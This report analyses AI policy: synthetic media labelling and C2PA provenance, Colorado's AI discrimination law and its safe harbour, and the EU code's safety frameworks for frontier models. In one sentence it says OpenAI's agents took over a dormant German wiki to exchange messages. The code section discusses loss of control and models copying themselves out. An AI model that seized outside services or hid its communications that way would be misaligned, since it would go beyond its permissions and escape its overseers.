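D-ID got the families' consent and help with the scripts before it animated images of women killed by domestic violence. TikTok and Bumble wanted toolmakers to embed more signals, which would make synthetic content easier for the two platforms to detect. Respeecher, which clones voices for films, warned that an obvious label could spoil the story. These positions are reasonable, but each is also convenient for the company that holds it.

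Leibowicz and Cardona let supporters choose the subject and level of detail of their case studies, and had to press them for more detail. They doubted that a voluntary exercise would get companies to publish enough of their difficult decisions. The case studies are useful for learning how companies reason, but they are weak evidence of compliance because the companies described their own conduct.

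Five more cases followed in November 2024, mostly about visible labels. *Towards Responsible AI Content* addressed Meta's concern that a label such as "made with AI" will convey almost nothing if most online content soon involves some AI. The Partnership wanted clearer criteria for which edits matter, but acknowledged that no list could be complete. Correcting the colours in a photograph is usually trivial, for example, but changing a politician's skin colour is not. The child-safety group Thorn and researchers at Stanford added that labels do little about AI-generated images of child abuse, which developers have to prevent when they build and release models.

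Leibowicz and Cardona's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (June 2025) summarises all the cases and describes them as a "limited sample". It recommends seeking people's consent even when their image is already public. It also suggests that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses, a service the Partnership had declined to provide.

### Labels for people and signals for machines

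The framework distinguishes direct disclosure, which a viewer sees or hears, such as a caption, from indirect disclosure, which is a signal that software reads. Its main example of indirect disclosure is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to Information Age, Adobe and Microsoft lead C2PA, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all moved to support it within one week in 2024.

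The standard attaches signed origin data, known as Content Credentials, to a file. For an AI-generated picture, it works roughly like this:

1. The image generator writes a record of which tool made the picture and when.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data, and adds it to the record. Changing even one pixel changes the hash.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company.
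4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. A mismatch means that someone has altered the picture or the record.
5. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, calls this data "tamperproof", which is true only in the sense that nobody can easily change the record without leaving a trace. Anyone can remove it, often by accident. Files can lose their metadata when people copy, reformat or upload them again, as Mondaq notes. A screenshot is a new file without the old record. A picture with no record may therefore be a genuine photograph or an AI image that has passed through a messaging app. Even a valid signature only shows who vouches for the record, so a signed picture can still be misleading.

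A watermark is harder to lose because it is a faint pattern in the content itself. Text can carry one too. In one simple method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model leans towards the favoured half. Ordinary text uses favoured words about 50% of the time. If marked text uses them 65% of the time, a passage of *n* words exceeds the expected number by this many standard deviations:

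*z* = (0.65*n* − 0.5*n*) / (0.5√*n*) = 0.3√*n*

For 200 words, *z* is 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 10,000 times. For 20 words, *z* is only 1.3, which about one unmarked passage in eight would reach. Short text is therefore very hard to watermark reliably, and thorough paraphrasing can remove the mark even from long text.

### Looking for the Partnership in the official texts

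The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024, in response to President Biden's executive order on AI. The report discusses C2PA by name as a way to record origin. Leibowicz and Cardona of the Partnership wrote in March 2024 that they would share their findings with NIST's AI safety institute. This establishes contact, but not which passages of the report, if any, came from them. The report surveys techniques and creates no duties, so it has no date of application.

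Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, and toolmakers to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The disclosure duty cannot have come from the framework, because the Commission had already proposed it in April 2021. The Act may instead have influenced the framework, since the Partnership says on its website that it considered the Act while drafting. Legislators added the duty on toolmakers after the framework came out, so that duty could have drawn on it. But Article 50 doesn't mention the Partnership or C2PA, or use the terms "direct" and "indirect disclosure". So far, only an overlap between its requirements and the framework has been shown.

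The evidence is better for the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts wrote the code in consultation with more than 187 participants. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Partnership and WITNESS joined the working groups. In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, the Partnership wrote that taking part "helped ensure" that its goals informed the policy. The table compares some of the Partnership's recommendations with the final text, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

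| Partnership's recommendation | Final code |
|---|---|
| Three layers of marking: signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint (a stored code for recognising a file) | The first two for most content; fingerprints optional |
| Marks built into the underlying model | Encouraged |
| Limited access to tools that detect AI content without relying on marks | Companies may limit them to verified experts |
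| A common icon, with flexible detail behind it | Optional EU icon |
| Research on how different groups understand labels | Optional |
| Public education | Encouraged |

The Partnership therefore got at least part of what it wanted on every point, but mostly as optional measures. Its clearest loss was on marking built into the model itself, which the first draft included and a later draft removed. This matters for downloadable models, because users can switch off a separate program that adds the watermark afterwards. The Partnership acknowledged that a mandate could burden small and open-source developers, but complained that the drafters had quickly removed an idea that had broad support in 2023.

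The code doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA may have gained more from it than the Partnership did. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. IPTC has its own metadata standard and an interest in the subject, but the code's text supports its view. The code requires companies to adopt established metadata standards, and states that signed metadata is the only kind of marking that has them. A company could in theory prove that something else works just as well, but using C2PA is much easier.

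California's AI Transparency Act, a 2024 law, applies to image, video and sound generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a "latent" disclosure and offer users a "manifest" one, which correspond to the Partnership's indirect and direct disclosure. The Act names neither the Partnership nor C2PA and refers only to widely accepted industry standards, so this is again overlap rather than proven influence. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's labelling duties began, which suggests that legislators had at least the EU's timetable in mind. The amendment also sets duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

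### What the law kept, dropped and added

| | Partnership, 2023 | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Creators and distributors | Organisations that publish deepfakes or certain texts | Toolmakers must offer one |
| Hidden mark | Best efforts | Required | Required |
| Consent of people shown | Recommended | Not in Article 50 | Not in the Act |
| List of harmful uses | 14 harms | Not in Article 50 | Not in the Act |
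| Public detection tool | Research and development | Required by the code, free for most users | Required, free |
| Penalty | None | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

Legislators kept disclosure, the easiest part of the framework to check. An inspector can test whether a picture has a mark but would struggle to test whether a company thought carefully about consent. The figure for EU fines comes from PPC Land (2026).

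Dropping consent matters most to the person in the picture. A label on a fake sexual image may protect viewers from deception, but it doesn't help the woman whose face appears in it. Privacy and abuse laws partly fill this gap. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the EU also banned intimate deepfakes from 2 December 2026, so one harm on the Partnership's list has its own ban. Nothing connects the ban to the list, and most governments would have recognised that harm without the Partnership's help.

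The EU's duty to label deepfakes is also narrower than the framework, whose category of creators includes hobbyists. The duty does not cover personal, non-professional use. A political party that publishes a fake video of an opponent has to label it, but a supporter who makes the same video at home for fun may not have to. The maker of the video tool still has to embed a mark, though this helps only if the mark survives and somebody looks for it.

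The marks are most likely to disappear on platforms, and California went further than the EU to prevent this. From 2027, large platforms in the state must show users any standard origin data they find and may not knowingly remove it, as far as this is technically feasible. The EU code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve such data.

The code's most useful addition is the requirement that each company give the public a free tool for checking whether its system made a particular file, although small providers may charge heavy users. However, a journalist with a suspicious video may have to try every company's tool in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example with a shared detector or a public signal in the file that identifies the right tool. The second draft had required a publicly readable watermark for this purpose, but according to the law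 firm Freshfields, the final code made it one option among several.

The code also covers text, which the framework mostly left out. Companies must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. By August, Anthropic had explained how it would mark text from its Claude models, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

### Early use

The EU's duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. As of 5 December, there is little to judge except who has signed the code. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking and detection.

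Only five of the Partnership's 18 supporters were among those 103: OpenAI, Synthesia, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the others, such as WITNESS, don't supply AI systems and had no reason to sign. The absence of Adobe and TikTok is more surprising, particularly as Adobe helped to lead C2PA. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the European Commission notes that they will have to convince each national authority that their measures are adequate. Signing is still less valuable than following a harmonised standard, because the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

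The companies that signed the code were partly promising to continue what they already did. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, linked the decision to Google's work on C2PA and on its own watermark, SynthID. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, pointed to labelling policies Meta had announced in February 2024. These existing practices made the code easier to accept, but they also make it hard to separate the effects of the Partnership, the code and the law.

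### Deception and the other dangers of advanced AI

Labels that reach the viewer can help against deception such as a fake speech by a candidate or a cloned voice in an advertisement. They do less against determined criminals, who can download a model that doesn't watermark its output. If people learn to expect labels on everything artificial, they may even trust the criminals' unlabelled fakes more.

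Most risks from advanced AI do not depend on anyone mistaking the source of a text or picture. Watermarking instructions for making a virus, or code for a cyberattack, does not make them less effective. The framework's list of harms includes espionage and acts of violence, but only where synthetic media contributes to them. The Partnership wrote separate guidance for developers of the most capable models.

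Marks could still help investigators trace text written by an autonomous agent. When OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, a text watermark might have let outsiders identify whose model was responsible, if the messages were long enough and nobody had reworded them. But the code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, because the results can mislead. A volunteer who noticed strange messages on the wiki might have had to ask a journalist or researcher to run the check.

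## Colorado's AI law and legal credit for following a recognised framework

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The law included a safe harbour, a clause that gives a company a legal defence if it follows a named framework. The legislature replaced the law two years later, before it took effect, and dropped the safe harbour.

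### The legislators' group and its host

State legislators had worked together on AI since 2022, according to IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter that about 60 of them signed. In 2023 several of them asked the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank in Washington, to host their discussions, according to its chief executive, who adds that FPF drafts no bills (Polonetsky, 2025, *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*). By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group included over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). James Maroney, a Connecticut senator, chaired its steering committee. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's law, and Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the Texas one, were members.

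The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes a group that alternated open sessions with outside experts and closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not reveal who had said what. The group endorsed no model bill, but members could publish their own drafts. In early 2025 it held a hearing on the Connecticut and Texas bills and on a framework for other states to adapt. The Consumer Federation of America, which testified, said the vast majority of invited witnesses represented industry.

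The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) called itself a neutral host, but more than 90% of its funding came from the private sector, which gave critics reason to doubt this. FPF's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* listed over 220 member companies and just over 20 advocates and civil society members. An executive of Workday, a human resources company with its own model bill, also presented to the legislators' group in March 2024, according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. This doesn't show that FPF steered the legislators, whose committee chose the speakers. But FPF did more than host the group. It helped find the speakers, and its staff members Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) wrote in *U.S. State AI Legislation* that it had also "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals".

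An attack over government money led the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) to stop hosting the group in February 2025. In an opinion piece for Fox News (2025), the investor Joe Lonsdale accused FPF of drafting state bills that continued President Biden's policies, and cited nearly $5 million in federal grants. He also argued that complicated rules favour large companies, which can afford to comply. FPF replied that the grants did not fund the group it hosted and that it had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with a conservative think tank. It withdrew to protect its reputation for neutrality. A Princeton University centre then took over as host, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

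### How much of the group's work reached Colorado

The clearest link is the phrase "substantial factor", which defines how much an automated system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Rice and colleagues report that Connecticut's SB 2 introduced the phrase in 2024 and that Colorado's law then adopted it. Rodriguez could have read it in Connecticut's published bill, but he also sat on the committee chaired by Maroney, the leading sponsor in Connecticut. The group's 2025 framework and FPF's own report, with its supplement of sample wording, appeared too late to influence the Colorado law.

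Colorado's threshold was stricter than the one in Workday's model bill, which covered only tools that were the "controlling factor" in a decision. Critics told The Record that employers would deny using the tools that way. Some of the model bill's other wording had made it into an early version of Connecticut's bill.

Colorado's definition of an AI system closely followed the OECD's 2023 wording, but legislators also edited the bill themselves. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), a system discriminated if it "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment. Under the final act, it discriminated only if its use resulted in such treatment. Companies still had to take care over foreseeable risks, so the change narrowed the definition of discrimination more than it narrowed their duty.

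### What a company had to prove

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of high-risk systems, and the companies using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A company using such a system also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system every year, notify people, explain refusals and offer an appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act. It gave legal credit in three ways:

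- Benchmark: the risk programme had to be reasonable in light of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, or ISO/IEC 42001, or an equally strict recognised framework.
- Presumption: if a company had met its specific duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise.
- Defence: a company that had broken the law could escape liability if it had found and corrected the violation itself and otherwise complied with the named frameworks.

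NIST, a government agency, organised its voluntary framework around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from private standards bodies, and auditors can certify a company against it.

Colorado's act listed NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as alternatives in its benchmark but joined them with "and" in the defence, so a company relying on the named frameworks needed both. A company that followed only one could argue that it counted as another recognised framework, but that framework then had to be at least as strict as Colorado's act. The European Commission had examined ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for the EU's AI Act. Colorado accepted it, together with NIST's framework, without requiring anyone to show that the pair matched the state's own rules.

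Texas passed a narrower law in 2025, House Bill 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its safe harbour protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or state agency guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001, so a company relying on it would have to argue that the standard is another recognised framework.

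### An employer whose software disfavours older applicants

Suppose a company in Denver with 500 employees uses software to rank job applicants. In one year, 600 applicants are under 40 and 400 are older. The software recommends 180 of the younger group (30%) and 60 of the older group (15%). The attorney general sues for age discrimination. Under the 2024 act, the case would have gone roughly like this:

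1. The attorney general argues that the company did not take reasonable care, because a simple comparison would have revealed the gap.
2. The company produces its risk programme, yearly assessment, notices and appeal records. If these meet the act's requirements, the court presumes reasonable care. The attorney general then has to rebut the presumption, perhaps with an email in which a manager noticed the gap and ignored it.
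3. If the yearly assessment was four months late, the company loses the presumption and has to rely on the defence. It must prove that it found the violation through its own review, adversarial testing or feedback it had encouraged, that it corrected the violation, and that it otherwise followed the frameworks.
4. If it proves all of this, it defeats the attorney general's claim.

A company with a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still have lost the defence if a newspaper had exposed the gap before the company looked for it.

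The rejected applicants could also have sued under ordinary discrimination law, where neither the presumption nor the defence applied. In one such case, a federal judge in May 2025 conditionally allowed applicants over 40 from across the United States to sue Workday jointly over its hiring tools, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation vs. the Latest Regulations*.

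In Texas the company would probably not need the safe harbour, because the attorney general there has to show that it intended to discriminate, and unequal results alone are not enough.

### From delay to replacement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs SB 24-205, with a start date of 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs SB 25B-004, which moves the start to 30 June 2026 |
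| 27 April 2026 | A federal court temporarily blocks enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which replaces the 2024 act |
| 1 January 2027 | Start date of SB 26-189 |

Polis had signed the original law despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and soon joined those who wanted to change it. The software companies' trade group proposed its own changes in December 2024 in a marked-up version of the act, BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, so they settled for a delay, as Government Technology reported. A task force that Polis convened then worked on a new framework for about six months. The replacement law included many of the task force's recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated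 Decision-Making Technology*.

Colorado also faced pressure from outside the state. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the US Justice Department later joined the lawsuit, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the court's April order as a temporary restraining order, so the order did not settle whether the act was constitutional. The Trump administration also issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Colorado's attorney general said he would not enforce the 2024 act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

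Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it 13 days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored both the original act and the replacement. xAI's lawsuit might still delay the new act's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

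### Which duties survived

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) kept most of the rights of individuals and removed most of the duties to look for discrimination.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Required | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after major changes | Removed |
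| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Documents from the developer | Required, including on tests for bias | Kept, but with less detail |
| Notice that a system is in use | Directly to the person where possible | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | The main reasons | A description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
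| Correction of personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | Removed |
| Defence for following a framework | Yes | Removed |
| Time to correct a violation | Only as part of the defence | Usually 60 days after a notice, until 2030 |

The new act gives no credit for following either framework. Such credit would have little use, since companies no longer have to run a risk programme or take special care. Companies instead get the 60-day correction period, whether or not they follow a framework, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act still gives some credit for following other laws. For example, a lender can use the refusal notice that federal law already requires if it also contains what Colorado requires.

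Under the new act, the Denver company does not have to compare its results by age. An older applicant will learn that software influenced the refusal and can ask for a person to reconsider it. But the applicant may never learn that the software recommends older people half as often as younger ones, because nobody has to calculate that figure and challenging a single refusal is a poor way to find a pattern across hundreds.

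The replacement improves on the original in some respects. A human reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the system, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. This addresses the problem of caseworkers approving recommendations in bulk, at least for people who request a review. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between the developer and the company using the system, and contracts generally can't shift that liability from one to the other.

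The act widens the law's coverage in some places and narrows it in others. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the act drops conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, which brings many more of them under the law. But most health-care organisations are exempt from its main duties except when they make employment decisions.

Colorado has dropped most of the borrowed wording. It replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", and the OECD's definition of AI with a definition of automated decision-making technology. The new definition covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that helps someone make a decision about a person. This includes a lender's program of hand-written rules, which may fall outside the EU's definition. But to get this coverage, Colorado gave up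 the international wording that was supposed to make laws compatible.

### Good practice or paperwork

The argument for safe harbours is that they give companies a reason to do more than the minimum. A company that expects credit for testing its software has a reason to pay for the tests and to correct the problems it finds instead of hiding them. The law can also keep up with practice, since Colorado's 2024 act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework. But this meant that NIST could have changed what a Colorado company had to prove without any vote in Colorado. If a later version had included less on bias, the defence would have become easier to use.

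Critics object that companies may collect documents without changing the software. The frameworks mostly describe how to manage risk and set no maximum for the gap between two groups of applicants. In *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, the Consumer Federation of America warned of "overbroad affirmative defenses" in the 2025 drafts. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made a related complaint to The Record about companies' own impact assessments. He argued that a company checking its own tool has an obvious conflict of interest, while an outside auditor has at least some independence.

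Colorado's defence was less open to this objection than a simple reward for certification would have been, because the company also had to find and correct the violation. Good records made it easier to qualify for the presumption, but it also required a yearly check that the system was not causing discrimination. The Texas safe harbour gives companies less incentive to adopt a framework, because a company that finds a violation through testing or feedback does not need one.

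There is little evidence to settle the argument. No company used Colorado's defence, because the act never took effect, and there is no good evidence that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate discriminate less than others. The nearest comparison is a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of certain hiring tools. Rice and colleagues report that researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace a person's judgement, and employers could decide whether theirs did. Some of the employers that posted neither an audit nor a notice may not have used such a tool, and outsiders could not tell which.

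Supporters of safe harbours can argue from this result that a duty without a reward achieved little, and critics can argue that companies allowed to judge themselves will take advantage of that. The critics' argument is stronger, because a safe harbour also depends on a company's own account of what it did unless somebody checks. Colorado put the burden of proof on the company, but this helps only in cases that the attorney general has the staff to bring. The legislature funded less than half of one additional post to implement the 2026 act.

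### Decisions about individuals, not advanced-AI risks

Both Colorado acts concern decisions about a particular person's job, loan, home, health care or similar opportunity. They would cover an AI agent that rejects job applicants, but not one that breaks into a hospital's network or helps someone make a weapon, because neither is a decision about anyone's access to a service. The 2024 act also did not restrict research or testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

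NIST's framework can be applied to many kinds of risk, but Colorado's risk programme only had to cover discrimination. A developer can keep a general-purpose chatbot outside the 2026 act by not offering it for decisions about people and by forbidding that use in its terms. The act has no test for the chatbot's other capabilities.

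## Company safety frameworks in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Companies began writing these plans voluntarily in 2023. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the code's safety chapter makes such a framework the usual way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The chapter deals directly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which purchasing guidelines, impact assessments and the standards for high-risk systems mostly leave out.

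### From a testing group's proposal to the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies". A company would state in advance which dangerous abilities its current safeguards could handle, how it would test for more dangerous ones, and when it would stop training or releasing models until the safeguards improved. Nobody knew when a model would become able to help someone make a weapon, so tying stricter safeguards to test results made more sense than tying them to a date.

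Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, with safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later.

In October 2023, the Partnership on AI released guidance for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. It offered up to 22 recommendations, depending on a model's abilities and how the developer planned to release it. They included outside evaluation, staged release and incident reporting. One release type was "closed development", in which a company keeps a model for its own use. The guidance put less emphasis than METR did on thresholds at which a developer should stop.

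Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Its papers describe how members test models and what a safety framework should contain. The main paper on frameworks appeared in November 2024, the same month as the first draft of the EU code, so it is better evidence of what companies already agreed on than of where the code's structure came from.

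Governments took up the idea in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. By METR's count, 12 companies had published frameworks by March 2025.

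Some of the EU code's duties came from the AI Act rather than the voluntary frameworks. Article 55 already required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The frameworks supplied a way to organise this work around thresholds and a decision to proceed or stop. The code's safety chapter does not mention METR, but it closely resembles the frameworks, and the drafters had obvious ways to learn of these ideas. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, worked at a research centre that had published on the regulation of advanced models, and another, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had advised the British government on AI safety.

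### What a developer has to do

Nine independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety chapter for the Commission. Suppose a developer that has signed the code is about to release a model that knows more biology than its last one. Under the text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, it begins by identifying the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

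- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of control over the model
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or damage to democracy, and describe how each could come about.

Next, the company sets risk tiers. For biology, the lowest tier might be a model that repeats what textbooks contain. A middle tier might be one that helps a graduate biologist grow a known virus, and the top tier one that guides a beginner through the whole process. These examples are hypothetical, because the code lets each company define its own tiers. It requires only that the company can measure the tiers and that the model has not yet reached at least one of them. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach a higher tier than any has so far.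 Voluntary frameworks seldom included such estimates.

The company then tests the model. Safeguards may stop a model from discussing viruses when it could otherwise explain how to make one, so the testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most tests. The company also tests the safeguards, including against people trying to break them. It reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant test so that officials can see what a score is based on.

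The company may then develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes such as underestimating the model in a test. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and withhold or recall it if necessary.

This step is weak because it leaves the most important judgement, what counts as "acceptable", to the company that profits from a release. The company must justify its definition, but the code sets no maximum probability or number of deaths. A developer could define its top tier for biology so strictly that no model would reach it for years, and the AI Office would have no figure in the code to cite against it. The drafters set no figure because nobody can yet estimate such risks precisely, and a wrong one might have stayed in force for a long time.

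The security measures are more exact, requiring a company to be able to protect an unreleased model against a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. This description follows a 2024 report on model theft by the research institute RAND almost word for word, except that RAND gave the budget in dollars. The chapter cites that report elsewhere, so this is its clearest borrowing from a nonstate text. The minimum does not require protection against foreign intelligence services, which have far more money, but companies must also plan for any other attackers they expect. A model is exempt if people can already download a more capable one.

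Independent evaluators must also test the model before release. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that passed, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give some outside researchers free access, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

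The company still chooses its evaluators, which need not be government bodies. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. This is not evidence of a breach, because another evaluator could have met the requirement. But the independence of private evaluators matters, because one that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason to be lenient. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

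Finally, the code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which Article 55 itself lacks. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

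A company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss, but a near miss can oblige it to reassess its framework and update its report on the model. The AI Office receives both updates, so it might learn of a narrowly prevented escape from them, though more slowly than from an incident report.

### What the drafters added to voluntary practice

| Step | Voluntary practice by 2024 | Code of 2025 |
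|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Each company chose its own | Four compulsory risks and a search for others |
| Set tiers | Common in frameworks | Measurable tiers, with forecasts |
| Test | Companies' own methods | Standards for rigour; samples go to the AI Office |
| Decide | Promise at Seoul to stop if necessary | Safety margin and written justification |
| Secure | Often stricter for more capable models | A defined minimum attacker |
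| Outside tests | At the company's discretion | Required, with two exceptions |
| Report incidents | Recommended by the Partnership | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

The drafters therefore kept the whole sequence and strengthened nearly every step. The British government did the reverse with the World Economic Forum's purchasing guidelines. The drafters could do this partly because the Act had already made the underlying duties compulsory.

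The code also borrows from outside AI. It recommends separating the managers who build models from those who monitor the risks, and having someone else check both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these arrangements reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. A chief risk officer who does not also run product development has less to lose by recommending a delay.

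The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the EU's clearest statement so far of how it expects developers to test and secure advanced models. CSET thought the chapter might also shape expectations in other countries.

### What changed between drafts

The Commission published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, and developers also had separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access.

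The most visible change was to the compulsory risks. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among them. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing the law. As a compromise, the final text leaves discrimination out of the four compulsory risks but requires companies to draw on a list that includes it when they search for others. A developer can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, but it must explain how it looked for one.

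Compliance with the code also became harder to measure. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained key performance indicators, which would have given officials something specific to check. The final chapter has none and relies heavily on the word "appropriate". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final chapter has ten, mostly because commitments were merged. Whistleblower protection no longer has its own commitment and is now listed as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, although EU law on whistleblowers still applies.

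Companies lost their most important argument, which was against compulsory outside assessment. The industry group CCIA Europe thought this requirement went beyond the Act, but the final code kept a version of it. Critics on the other side thought the code gave officials information too late. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, complained that the AI Office would see the key documents only once a model was on the market. The final text doesn't require the AI Office to approve a release. The company must deliver its report by the day of release, but the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the company sends the main justification at once.

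### Who signed and what the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission says the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

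Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office by other means that it does. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily, but following the code is not conclusive evidence of it. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code itself. However, a signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its best evidence that it was meeting its legal duties.

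Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

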